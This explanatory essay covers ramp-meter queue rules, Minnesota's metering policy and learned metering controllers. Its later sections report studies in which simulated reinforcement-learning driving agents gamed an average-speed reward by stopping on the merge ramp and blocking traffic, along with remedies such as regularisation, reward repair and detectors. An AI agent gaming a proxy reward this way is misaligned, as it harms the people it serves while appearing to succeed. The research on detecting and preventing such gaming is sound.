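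A driver who waits on the ramp gets some of the time back on a faster motorway. People on the street get nothing back.

In a 2014 survey reported by FHWA, 58 per cent of agencies in large metropolitan areas named the shape of their existing ramps as an obstacle to installing meters, and 17 per cent had met opposition from local agencies. A traffic signal on the street can also cause spillback by sending cars to the ramp faster than the meter releases them, so the federal *Freeway Management & Operations Handbook* advises coordinating the signal with the meter. San Diego, where many ramps were too short, worked with the agencies that ran the street signals to reduce the effect of long queues.

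### The worked example on a short ramp

In the worked example, the ramp had room for any queue. Suppose instead that it holds 40 cars, or about 1,000 feet of cars in single file. In the peak hour 600 cars arrive and the meter admits 400, so the ramp fills in 12 minutes.

If the meter then admits cars as fast as they arrive, the queue stays at 40 and the street stays clear. But 4,200 vehicles an hour reach a bottleneck that can carry 4,000, so traffic breaks down and the outflow drops to 3,800. The mainline queue grows to 320 vehicles by the end of the hour and takes another 16 minutes to clear. The delay is 170.7 vehicle-hours on the mainline and 47.7 on the ramp, or about 218 in all. The total would be 125 with unlimited storage and 267 without a meter, so the short ramp removes about two-thirds of the benefit of metering.

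| Room on the ramp (cars) | Minutes until it fills | Longest mainline queue (vehicles) | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 267 |
| 40 | 12 | 320 | 218 |
| 80 | 24 | 240 | 180 |
| 120 | 36 | 160 | 152 |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | 125 |

If the ramp has room for 40 cars, one more space would save a little over one vehicle-hour in every peak. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the constraint, the amount the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. A second lane along the whole ramp would double the room and save 38 vehicle-hours.

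All of the saving comes from the first 12 minutes, when the meter postpones the breakdown. Once the mainline has broken down, the 40 cars on the ramp are only waiting in a different place. If the operator let them all go at that point, total delay would still be about 218 vehicle-hours. (On a real road, holding them might still keep an exit clear or smooth the merge.)

The rule that keeps the queue at 40 cars also does little to limit waiting. During the peak, the meter releases 600 cars an hour, so a driver who joins the queue waits four minutes. When the peak ends, arrivals fall to 200 an hour and the meter releases only 200, so a driver who joins then waits 12 minutes.

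### A price on blocking the street

The operator could also ignore the storage limit and keep admitting 400 vehicles an hour. Total delay on the motorway and in the ramp queue would then be 125 vehicle-hours, 93 fewer than if the operator respected the limit. However, by the end of the peak, 160 cars would be standing in a line three-quarters of a mile long on the local street, which would not clear until an hour after the ramp first filled. The saving would disappear if the blocked street delayed 1,400 other vehicles by four minutes each.

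Suppose the operator penalizes spillback at two vehicle-hours for each minute the street is blocked. An hour of blocking then adds a penalty of 120 vehicle-hours and saves 93, so the street stays clear. Now suppose the capacity drop is 15 per cent instead of 5, the top of the range that Hegyi and colleagues report. Respecting the storage limit now leads to 581 vehicle-hours of delay, and ignoring it still leads to 125. Blocking the street therefore saves 456 vehicle-hours for the same penalty of 120, so the penalty no longer keeps the queue off the street.

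A limit protects the street in both cases, but it adds 93 vehicle-hours in one and 456 in the other. It would add as many if the street were nearly empty, which is the best argument for using a penalty instead. The argument for a limit is partly practical, since it needs only a detector at the top of the ramp. To set a fair penalty, the operator has to know how many people the queue delays and by how much.

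Limits can also conflict with one another. In this example, the meter cannot keep the mainline below capacity and the street clear while allowing everyone's trip, so the operator has to decide in advance which of the three to give up. Even limits that don't conflict can't always be met, because when a jam on the mainline blocks the merge, cars can't leave the ramp even on a green light.

### How agencies write queue rules

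FHWA advises agencies to set a policy on maximum waits, be ready to justify it in public, and check ramp queues regularly. It cites MnDOT as an example, which keeps waits under four minutes on local ramps and under two on ramps between motorways so that queues stay off nearby streets.

A limit on waiting time keeps the queue off the street only if the ramp is long enough. In the worked example, four minutes of arrivals is 40 cars, which just fit on the ramp. On a ramp with room for 20, the queue would reach the street when drivers were waiting only two minutes. An operator who wants to protect both ramp drivers and street traffic therefore needs a limit on queue length as well as one on waiting time.

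Queue rules matter more as meters begin to respond to distant traffic, because such a meter can hold cars at a ramp even when the motorway there looks clear. Caltrans' *U.S. 101 Metering Lights Will Adjust in Real Time to Lessen Congestion* (2025) describes this change between Sunnyvale and Brisbane, south of San Francisco, where the new meters, unlike the old ones, respond to conditions downstream. The stated aim is to reduce congestion on the mainline, though several cities along the route helped to introduce the system.

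A city can also set its own limits, as Pleasanton, another Californian city, did in its *Resolution in Support of Activating the Eastbound I-580 On Ramp Metering System*. The council called metering very effective at improving traffic flow and reducing collisions, but attached conditions to its consent. The city and Caltrans would spend nine months adjusting the meters and the nearby street signals. If the council found then or later that a meter was causing "unacceptable increases in traffic delays or congestion", Caltrans would have to switch it to constant green or to the "demand rate" for as long as it took to remove the problem. Caltrans also could not use the meters to divert regional traffic onto city roads.

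The demand rate is the override from the worked example, in which cars leave the ramp as fast as they arrive. The terms don't set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable", so the council decides what counts. The council answers to the people on the street but not to most of the drivers on Interstate 580, and the clause doesn't require it to consider those drivers' delay.

### Minnesota after the shutdown

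Minnesota took more than a year to settle on its limits. In the meantime, it ran the meters on looser settings and for only four hours a day. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), the second official study, compares this period with the strict metering of 2000. It reports that in 2001 motorway speeds were 5 to 10 per cent lower, travel times 5 to 10 per cent longer and traffic volume 5 per cent lower. Crashes in the first seven months of 2001 were 15 per cent above the average for the same months of the previous three years.

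These figures do not show the effect of the four-minute limit. The evaluators collected their traffic data from 10 to 28 September 2001, when the meters were releasing cars so quickly that observers found no queues on the ramps in the study. The automated system with waiting limits started in March 2002, on 30 per cent of the meters in the study area, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the same work, *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). The figures therefore compare strict metering with metering that only spaces cars out.

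The figures are rough even for that purpose. The average speed in the second study was about 40 miles an hour, 25 per cent below the 53.5 recorded with the meters on in 2000, not 5 to 10 per cent. The two averages probably aren't comparable, because test cars measured speed in 2000 and road detectors measured it in 2001. The attacks of 11 September also happened on the second day of data collection and may have changed how people travelled.

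The change in opinion is easier to interpret, because interviewers put the same question to random samples of travellers each time.

| | Strict metering, autumn 2000 | No metering, autumn 2000 | Interim metering, autumn 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 24% | 8% | 26% |
| Modify the system | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| Shut the meters down | 21% | 23% | 14% |

The U.S. Department of Transportation attributes the fall in support for a shutdown to limits on waiting. The explanation is plausible, but drivers had experienced almost no waiting, rather than waits of up to four minutes. In the same survey, people rated several options from 1 to 10. The least popular, at 3.9, was waiting longer than they did at the time but never more than six minutes. Shutting down every meter permanently scored 4.2. Cambridge Systematics points out that people who rejected six minutes might still accept a shorter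 limit if traffic improved, and MnDOT settled on a four-minute limit.

### How the four-minute limit works

Besides limiting waits, MnDOT's new policy rules out queues that back up on to adjacent roads. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin, 2005) describes the control method that MnDOT built around the policy. Its objective is still to maximise motorway throughput, as ZONE's was, but subject to a maximum wait.

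Every 30 seconds, the method estimates the number of cars on each ramp and calculates

minimum release rate = cars in the queue ÷ maximum wait

With 40 cars and a limit of four minutes, the minimum is ten cars a minute, or 600 an hour. The method also divides the motorway into overlapping zones of up to about three miles. For each zone it works out how much ramp traffic the road can take, much as ZONE did, and shares this total between the ramps in proportion to demand. If a zone can take 900 vehicles an hour from two ramps with equal demand, each ramp gets 450. If one ramp has a minimum of 600, it gets 600 and the other gets 300. If the other ramp has a minimum of 400, it gets 400, and the zone takes in 100 an hour more than it can carry, because the method puts the ramp minimums ahead of keeping the mainline flowing.

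The formula guarantees a four-minute wait only if the rate doesn't fall before the last car in the queue has left. When fewer cars arrive, the queue shortens and the minimum rate falls with it. In the worked example, a driver who joined the 40-car queue just as the peak ended would wait nearly six minutes if the meter stayed at its minimum rate.

### What the limit cost

Michalopoulos and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of two Twin Cities motorways, using traffic counts from six afternoons during the shutdown. Compared with ZONE, it cut total ramp delay by between 63 and 81 per cent. At one ramp on Trunk Highway 169, the longest wait fell from 22 minutes to less than one. But combined delay on the motorways and ramps rose by between 31 and 133 per cent.

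The new method also compared poorly with no metering. Total delay was 2 to 4 per cent lower on two afternoons and 5 to 11 per cent higher on the other four. However, the mainline had less delay on most days and fewer stops, which may mean fewer crashes.

The simulation probably overstates how much the limit increases delay. Its figures imply that ZONE cut total delay by 15 to 54 per cent compared with no metering, whereas the shutdown showed no clear effect of metering on total travel time. The simulation did not allow drivers to change their route or time of travel, although real drivers did.

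Some of the loss also came from how the method worked rather than from the four-minute limit itself. On one afternoon that Michalopoulos and colleagues report in detail, the longest wait was under two minutes at 13 of the 17 metered ramps on Highway 169, so the meters there could have held cars longer. The longest wait exceeded four minutes at three other ramps and reached 7.6 minutes at one of them.

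A likely reason is that the method estimates the queue by multiplying the length of the ramp by an assumed density of waiting cars, without accounting for how much of the ramp the queue covers. On a 750-foot ramp releasing 600 cars an hour, this gives about 26 cars and a minimum rate of about 400 an hour, even if only five cars are waiting. A later summary from Minnesota's Local Road Research Board (LRRB) supports this explanation. It reports that researchers improved the method's performance while keeping to the four-minute policy, mostly by estimating the queue more accurately. MnDOT postponed deciding whether to adopt the changes.

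Michalopoulos and colleagues also varied the waiting limit. On Highway 169, raising it from four minutes to seven reduced total travel time. On Interstate 94, which was more congested, total travel time rose with the limit, because the extra waiting on the ramps outweighed the improvement on the mainline. A single limit for the whole region therefore reduces total travel time on some roads but increases it on others. However, drivers can check a single limit by timing their own wait.

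### Penalties and limits in learned controllers

Designers of learned controllers face the same choice between costs and limits. Mehamlia and colleagues chose a cost. At each step, their agent's reward is

1.5 × merge speed + upstream speed + 0.5 × downstream speed − 2 × merge occupancy − upstream occupancy − ramp queue − 20 × spillback term

Speeds and occupancies are expressed as fractions of reference values, and the queue as a fraction of the space on the ramp. The spillback term is zero until the ramp is 90 per cent full, then rises steadily to 1 when the ramp is full.

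The speed and occupancy terms together can vary by about six points, so the penalty for a full ramp exceeds any gain from better traffic in a single step. But the agent maximises its reward over many steps, and if filling the ramp raised those terms by one point a step, the agent would recover a penalty of 20 in about 23 steps. The reward also appears to stop falling once the ramp is full, in which case the penalty would be the same for two cars on the street as for fifty.

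The penalty worked fairly well in the simulation. The agent cut total travel time by 35 per cent compared with no metering and averaged 69 seconds of spillback per simulated hour, far less than ALINEA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ALINEA, since Mehamlia and colleagues do not describe giving it the queue override that its designers used in Paris. The ramp was also a hard test for any meter, because it held only about 27 cars and at least 1,400 arrived every hour.

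The results also show that a penalty controls spillback only loosely. Mehamlia and colleagues trained other agents with the same reward and traffic but different information about the road, and average spillback ranged from 38 to 94 seconds. It also varied widely from hour to hour, with a standard deviation of 96 seconds for the agent that averaged 69. An engineer who wanted no more than a minute of spillback could not calculate the right penalty from the formula and would have to train an agent and measure its spillback.

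*Reinforcement Learning–Based Ramp Metering Strategy Considering Queue Management* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deals with spillback by adding an "action replacement module" to the controller. In a design of this kind, the module checks the agent's choice before it reaches the signal and replaces it if necessary. Suppose 38 cars are waiting on a ramp with room for 40, ten more will arrive in the next minute, and the agent chooses to release five. That would leave 43 cars on the ramp, so the module releases at least eight instead.

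Yang and colleagues particularly want to prevent spillback during training. An agent that is only penalized for filling the ramp has to do so many times before it learns not to, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a real street. A module that replaces the agent's unsafe actions can prevent this mistake from the first day. But because the module always corrects the agent, the agent may never learn to manage the queue itself and could choose poorly whenever the module failed.

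A controller can also enforce a queue limit by forecasting traffic and considering only plans that keep the queue within bounds. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, argue that predictive controllers can enforce strict limits in this way, but that such limits are hard to build into learning agents. Their system uses a predictive controller to set the basic metering rates under strict limits and a learning agent to make small adjustments.

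Ma and colleagues acknowledge that predictive control depends heavily on the accuracy of its traffic model. If a controller in the worked example forecast 500 cars an hour at the ramp when 600 were arriving, it would calculate that the ramp had room for 24 minutes of metering. The ramp would fill in 12 minutes, and the queue would then spill onto the street unless the controller had already corrected its forecast.

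## Simulated agents that learned to block the ramp

Researchers have trained AI agents to improve traffic at a simulated motorway merge, and some of the agents learned to stop cars from merging. Each agent controls the acceleration of a few vehicles among many human-driven ones, rather than a traffic signal. But a car that stops on a single-lane ramp holds up everyone behind it, as a red light does. The designer also has to choose an objective, as a ramp meter's operator does. If that objective gives too little weight to the people waiting, a signal that stays red and a car that never merges can both score well.

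The ramp-blocking agents existed only in simulation, but similar controllers have driven on real roads. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers used in a highway test with 100 automated vehicles. As of 2023, the test was the largest field test of vehicles designed to smooth traffic.

### The merge simulation

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of reward hacking. Researchers had already reported many individual cases, but few had studied when it happens. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for four tasks, including traffic control, and trained agents of varying capability on each.

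In the merge task, cars from a ramp join a busy mainline. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get close to the car in front. The agent drives the rest. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just ahead and behind, and sets how hard its cars accelerate or brake. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. In one version of the task, the proxy replaces commute time with the mean velocity of all the cars.

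A neural network made the agent's decisions, and the researchers varied its size by a factor of at least 100. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the mainline slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Mean velocity rose, but the average commute also got longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

Agents with networks below a certain size merged, but above that size the proxy reward suddenly jumped and the true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that a designer who extrapolated from smaller networks would not have predicted it. In the traffic task, the true reward also fell when the researchers let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

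They also tried to detect bad agents automatically, without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, which in this task had a network of only four hidden units. Given a random pair of one acceptable and one problematic agent, the three detectors identified the problematic one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Checking commute times would have worked better. Commute times are easy to record in a simulation, but measuring them on a real road requires following individual vehicles, whereas fixed road sensors can measure speed.

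### Why stopping raises the average

Stopping raises the average because mainline cars greatly outnumber ramp cars and no longer have to slow down for them. Suppose 20 cars a minute drive along a one-mile stretch of mainline and one car a minute joins from the ramp. When the ramp cars merge, everyone travels at 50 miles an hour. When a ramp car stops instead, the mainline speeds up to 60. At any moment there are then 20 cars moving at 60 and one standing still, so the average speed is

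20 × 60 ÷ 21 = 57 miles an hour

For every minute that the stopped driver loses, the 20 mainline drivers save 12 seconds each, or four minutes in total. That might be worthwhile if only one car ever waited, but other cars queue behind it. Once five are waiting, they lose five minutes for every four that the mainline drivers save. The average speed of all 25 cars is then 20 × 60 ÷ 25, or 48, which is lower than when everyone merged.

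An average that counted every waiting car would therefore stop rewarding the agent for blocking the ramp at about the point where blocking began to do harm. In a simulation, the average may never fall that far, because the ramp holds only a limited number of cars and the rest are not counted.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds. In a weighting error, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time as a sign of congestion. In a scope error, it measures over too small an area or too short a time. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

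They tested four proxies in the traffic task.

| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weighting | No drop |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weighting | Sudden drop |
| Velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Sudden drop |
| Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden drop |

The acceleration proxy probably did no harm because it still rewarded short commutes, so an agent had nothing to gain from leaving cars on the ramp. At worst, the agent would drive more jerkily than its designers wanted. But weighting errors are not always safe, since the lane-change proxy was also one and caused a sudden drop.

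The lack of a drop also doesn't mean that every agent trained on the acceleration proxy drove well. For the detection test, one of the researchers labelled agents by comparing their true rewards. The researcher marked seven of the ten agents trained with a weighting error on the merge, apparently the acceleration proxy, as problematic. An agent can do badly without exploiting anything, for example because it has learned too little.

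The same three errors can occur in the objective of a ramp meter. An operator who counts travel time on the mainline but not on the ramp makes a scope error. Whether a minute on the ramp should count for more than a minute in a jam is a question of weighting. The classification helps a designer look for mistakes, but it doesn't show which ones matter. In the traffic task, only training an agent and checking the true reward revealed which ones mattered.

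### Training agents to stay close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same merge task to test a remedy. Their base policy was a neural network that imitated the standard model of human driving, and every agent started as a copy of it. The agent trained on average speed therefore drove normally at first and then learned to stop.

The proxy differed from the true reward in only one term. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), a later paper that used the same task, lists three terms for each reward. Both rewards include acceleration and the gap between cars, with the same weights. The third term is velocity in the proxy and commute time in the true reward.

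The table shows the true reward, in thousands, for the median of five training runs. Rewards are negative because commute time counts as a loss, so a reward closer to zero is better.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best regularisation | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The agent trained on the proxy alone did about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. An agent trained on the proxy with regularisation, which penalises moving too far from some starting point, did better than ordinary driving. It achieved 84 per cent of the gain from training on the true reward.

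These results show that agents can learn to block the ramp, but they don't indicate how often this would happen. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that agents would optimise the proxy thoroughly and reward hacking would occur without regularisation. That is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but less thorough training might have produced an agent that still merged.

Average speed met Laidlaw and colleagues' test for a reasonable proxy because it correlated positively with the true reward in the driving of the base policy, which imitated human drivers. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same task, but they measured it in the driving of agents in training, so the two findings are compatible. A proxy that looks sound when a designer checks it against ordinary traffic can still fail once an agent starts to optimise it.

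### How the penalty works

The best-performing method replaces the proxy with

regularised score = proxy reward − strength × √divergence

The divergence measures how differently two policies spread their time over situations and actions. It grows quickly when the agent spends much of its time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose human drivers stand still on the ramp for one moment in a thousand, and the agent's policy differs only in how long it stands still. An agent that stood still for two moments in a thousand would have a √divergence of about 0.03. For an agent that stood still half the time, it would be about 16, or 500 times as much. The agent therefore incurs almost no penalty for waiting briefly for a gap but a large one for blocking the ramp, even though the penalty has no term for ramps.

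Nobody can calculate this divergence exactly for a busy road, so a second neural network estimates it by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's.

A simpler kind of penalty compares what the agent does in each situation with what the base policy would do there. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can fail because small changes in action may add up and lead to very different situations. In two of their other tasks, this penalty did not improve on the base policy. On the merge, it worked almost as well as the better method, with a best result of −1.29. This may be because a driver who stops on the ramp is already acting very differently from other drivers.

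Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × divergence)) ÷ r

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the √divergence is 0.5, so that the amount to subtract is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. An agent that gains 0.45 on the proxy must then gain at least 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08, on the true reward. An agent that gains 0.3 on the proxy gets no assurance, because the bound is negative and its true reward could have fallen.

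The guarantee applies only if the agent never enters a situation that the base policy never enters. It also depends on r, which a designer who can't measure the true reward has to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues prove with an example that even when better policies exist, the bound may stay at or below zero for all of them. Since the comparison is with ordinary driving, the bound can guarantee only an improvement on present traffic, and the result may still be far from the best possible. An excellent manoeuvre that human drivers never attempt would incur the same kind of penalty as blocking the ramp.

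### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The penalty has to be strong enough. Laidlaw and colleagues report the median true reward for a range of strengths, including these:

| Strength | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

At the weakest of these settings, the agents did about as badly as with no penalty. At 0.00002 the median was good, but the five runs varied so much that at least one must have done very badly.

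Liu and colleagues object that identifying the best setting in such a comparison requires the true reward, which a designer would not know in practice. This is a fair criticism of the −1.15 figure, but it weakens the general approach less, because the two strongest settings also beat the base policy's −2.28. A designer who chose too strong a penalty would lose part of the improvement but still avoid blocking the ramp.

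Their second, more serious criticism is that agents regularised in this way still entered some situations that the base policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't hold. They traced this to the second neural network, which had received too little training to recognise these situations. More training greatly reduced the problem. Their own method assumes a value for the correlation and trains the agent against the worst true reward that would fit that value. When they scored the traffic agents on 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, this method gave higher and steadier results than the original one. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

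Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from the mean-velocity reward and ask for comparisons between a complete run by the current agent and one by the base policy. Their program learns a correction from these comparisons, which mainly lowers the score of behaviour that the proxy overrated. It then trains a new agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process. On the merge, the resulting agents drove better than the base policy, but the method had no clear advantage there over learning a whole reward from comparisons.

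Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the comparisons with the true reward instead of collecting them from people, so every comparison accounted for how long the ramp drivers had waited. A person who saw only the mainline would prefer the run in which the ramp was blocked, and the correction would then make the reward worse.

Designers who already know about the problem can add terms to the reward that make a car score badly if it never merges. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises agents for lengthening queues on the mainline or in the acceleration lane, and adds a "deadlock" penalty that grows as a merging car nears the end of that lane. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a successful merge accounts for three-tenths of the reward as long as the car does not collide.

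### Cars that have not yet entered

Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, had already found a separate flaw in average speed as an objective. A simulation covers a limited stretch of road, and cars are due to enter it at a set rate. Cars that have no room to enter wait outside and are not counted in the average. An agent can therefore raise the average by slowing down just after it enters, which keeps other cars out and gives those ahead enough space to reach full speed.

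The same flaw can let an agent score well while blocking a ramp. In the example of the one-mile stretch, suppose the simulated ramp has room for three cars. With the ramp full, the average speed is 20 × 60 ÷ 23, or about 52 miles an hour, which is higher than the 50 when everyone merges. It stays at 52 however many more cars are waiting outside the simulation. In Pan and colleagues' terms, leaving those cars out is a scope error, in addition to an ontological one.

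Earlier researchers using Flow, the traffic software used in all these merge experiments, had judged their agents by average speed, so critics did not invent the measure to make a point.

Cui and colleagues tested three rewards on a single-lane mainline 700 metres long with a 200-metre ramp. Each hour, 2,000 cars were due to enter on the mainline and 200 on the ramp. One mainline car in ten was automated, and a central controller drove up to five of these at a time. The original Flow reward was higher when speeds were close to a target and lower when gaps between cars were small. The second was average speed, and the third was outflow, the number of vehicles leaving the network per hour.

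The table gives averages over 100 simulated runs of 1,000 seconds each. The last column is an estimate based on comparing the roughly 611 cars due in that time with the number that entered.

| Reward | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour | Average speed (metres per second) | Cars still outside at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driving) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 | 132 |
| Original Flow reward | 1,769 | 1,725 | 19.0 | 120 |
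| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 | 220 |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 | 93 |

The agent trained on average speed had the highest average speed and the lowest outflow. It moved 11 per cent fewer cars than human drivers and left many more outside. The agent trained on outflow moved 16 per cent more cars than human drivers, at more than twice their average speed, but ranked only third out of four on speed.

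Cui and colleagues also trained agents that each drove one car and collected their own reward, and here rewarding average speed failed in a different way. When average speed was the only reward, an automated car stopped on the mainline and let the ramp traffic pass. Outflow fell to 271 cars an hour and average speed to 1.5 metres per second, so the agents did poorly even on the measure they were rewarded for.

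The agents learned to block the ramp because each one received the average speed as a reward every half-second while it stayed on the road. If a car drives the 700 metres at the same speed as everyone else, its rewards always add up to 1,400, because a faster trip gives more reward per step but takes fewer steps. A car that stayed for all 2,000 steps of a run at an average of 1.5 would receive about 3,000. A bonus for leaving the road raised outflow from 271 to 1,745.

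A better objective doesn't guarantee a better result. Cui and colleagues also trained a controller with outflow as its reward on a much longer road, a simplified version of a merge on Interstate 696 in Michigan that was more than eight kilometres long. The controller, which controlled up to 30 cars, achieved an outflow of only 367 cars an hour, compared with 937 for human drivers. Training was difficult because the reward came long after the actions that produced it and depended mostly on cars far from the merge. Average speed was higher than in human traffic, at 19.6 metres per second against 16.3, so a researcher who checked only speed would have reported a success. Controllers that acted only near the merge achieved outflows of just over 1,010 cars an hour.

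### Including the wait outside in average speed

Average speed can also be repaired by starting the clock earlier. Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, in *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control*, propose a "boundary-aware" measure:

speed of a vehicle = distance driven on the simulated road ÷ time since it was due to enter

The clock stops when the vehicle leaves or the simulation ends. Time spent waiting outside therefore counts as time at zero speed.

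Suppose two cars are due to enter a 1,000-metre road at the same moment, and the speed limit is 20 metres per second. Under one plan, both enter at once and slow each other to 16. Under another, the second car waits outside for 50 seconds until the first has left the road, and each drives at 20. Ordinary average speed is higher under the second plan, at 20 compared with 16. The boundary-aware measure includes the wait, so the second car takes 100 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, which is a speed of 10. This lowers the second plan's average to 15, below the first plan's 16.

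Veksler and colleagues used this measure to evaluate a system that tells cars with adaptive cruise control how much space to leave ahead. In simulations of a four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, the system raised average speed by up to 10.6 per cent compared with human-driven traffic. Because the measure counts delayed entries, the system could not have achieved this just by keeping cars out.

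The measure has its own weakness because it averages speeds. Suppose the two cars must wait a total of 100 seconds and can then drive at 20. If each waits 50 seconds, each car's speed, counting the wait, is 10. If one car waits the whole 100 seconds, the speeds are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3. The measure is therefore higher when one driver does all the waiting. Zhang and Levinson's proposal for ramp meters does the reverse, giving more weight to each further minute of a long wait.

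The reward that Veksler and colleagues used to train their agent does not have this bias. At each step, the reward falls for every vehicle due on the road, in proportion to how far its speed is below the limit. Vehicles still outside count as stationary. Summed over a run, this is in effect total delay, including the wait to enter. The total is 25 seconds for the plan in which both cars enter at once and 50 for the plan in which one waits. For the 100 seconds of waiting, the total is the same however the two cars share it.

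### What outflow leaves out

Rewarding outflow does not necessarily stop an agent from blocking the ramp. In the simulation by Cui and colleagues, 2,000 cars an hour were due on the mainline, more than the 1,804 an hour that their best agent got through, so an agent could match that outflow without letting a single car off the ramp. Cui and colleagues describe outflow as robust to manipulation because an agent that keeps cars out will eventually have fewer cars leaving. This is true when an agent holds back traffic in general, but it need not be true when only the ramp drivers wait.

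It might even do better, since the merging cars caused the stop-and-go traffic. With the ramp blocked, the mainline might carry nearly all of its 2,000 cars, and outflow would rise while 200 drivers an hour were kept off the mainline. The experiment could not test this because all the automated cars were on the mainline. In the earlier worked example, closing the ramp scored worst on throughput, but only because the mainline did not have enough traffic to fill the bottleneck by itself.

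Outflow, like any throughput count, also does not reflect when cars leave during the counting period. It differed between policies in Cui and colleagues' runs because many cars had not left when the runs ended. Total delay reflects timing but not who waits.

Cui and colleagues mention another possible objective, minimising the longest delay of any vehicle, which would prevent "starvation", the computing term for when a user never gets a turn. They focused on efficiency instead. A designer could combine the two aims by maximising outflow subject to a limit on the longest wait, as Minnesota did for its ramp meters.

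## Was Minnesota's ramp metering specification gaming?

The simulated agents blocked a ramp because their reward gave too little weight to the people on it. ZONE, the rule that ran Minnesota's meters before the shutdown, had no term for people on ramps either, and by the late 1990s some of them were waiting 20 minutes. To call this a real case of specification gaming, one has to accept four premises:

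1. The objective, mainline traffic flow, stood in for something broader.
2. The system optimised that objective.
3. The outcome was worse by the broader standard.
4. The designers did not intend that outcome.

If any of these is false, the long waits may still have been bad policy, but they were not specification gaming.

### Flow as a stand-in for something broader

According to Levinson on Streets.mn, MnDOT's engineers defended high flow and high speed by arguing that these reduced total delay. They were therefore treating flow as a means to something else, which supports the premise.

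One could object that ZONE carried out a policy and was not a proxy for a broader goal. Michalopoulos and colleagues describe two policies a road agency can choose: "freeway first," which protects the mainline, and "balanced," which also tries to avoid long ramp delays and spillback. They class ZONE as freeway first. If priority for through traffic was the goal itself, there was no broader goal for flow to misrepresent.

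But a public agency has to justify such a priority, and MnDOT's engineers did so by appealing to total delay. To meet the legislature's order, the official evaluators at Cambridge Systematics asked more broadly whether the benefits of metering outweighed its impacts and costs. They also set a separate goal of identifying effects on surface streets and transit. The premise therefore holds, but there are at least two candidates for the broader standard, total delay and the balance of all benefits and costs.

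### How far ZONE optimised

ZONE set metering rates by following rules rather than by searching for good solutions. According to Michalopoulos and colleagues, it chose a rate by comparing ramp traffic with a series of thresholds, which were based on the previous 15 days of traffic data and on multipliers that engineers had set from experience. It calculated a second rate from the occupancy at downstream detectors, and the meter used the more restrictive of the two.

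Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. By that definition ZONE had almost none, and it could not have found a trick that its engineers had not written into it. The best reply is that the whole department was the optimiser, including the engineers who set the multipliers and extended the system to about 430 meters. Their rule also gave ramp drivers the longer wait whenever its two calculations disagreed.

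The rule served the mainline very well. In a simulation of Trunk Highway 169 by Michalopoulos and colleagues, mainline traffic stopped 12 to 15 times as often under ZONE's replacement as under ZONE. The premise is therefore true if optimising means pursuing one goal hard, but false if it means searching in a way that can surprise the designer, as the ramp-blocking agents did.

### Whether the outcome was worse

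The official evaluation estimated that the old system was worth $40 million a year more than no metering, with almost no change in total travel time. Cambridge Systematics argues that the travel time result understates the benefit. The average freeway trip in the test corridors lasted 20 to 24 minutes, about twice as long as a drive along the test section, so a typical commuter would have lost at least five minutes during the shutdown instead of two and a half. The regional total already includes part of that loss because it adds up all the metered corridors, but it leaves out delay on unmetered roads further out.

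The same evaluation contains evidence on the other side. When the meters were turned off, queues stopped spilling back into nearby junctions at all but a few ramps. The dollar total leaves out local streets, so it doesn't penalize the old system for blocking them.

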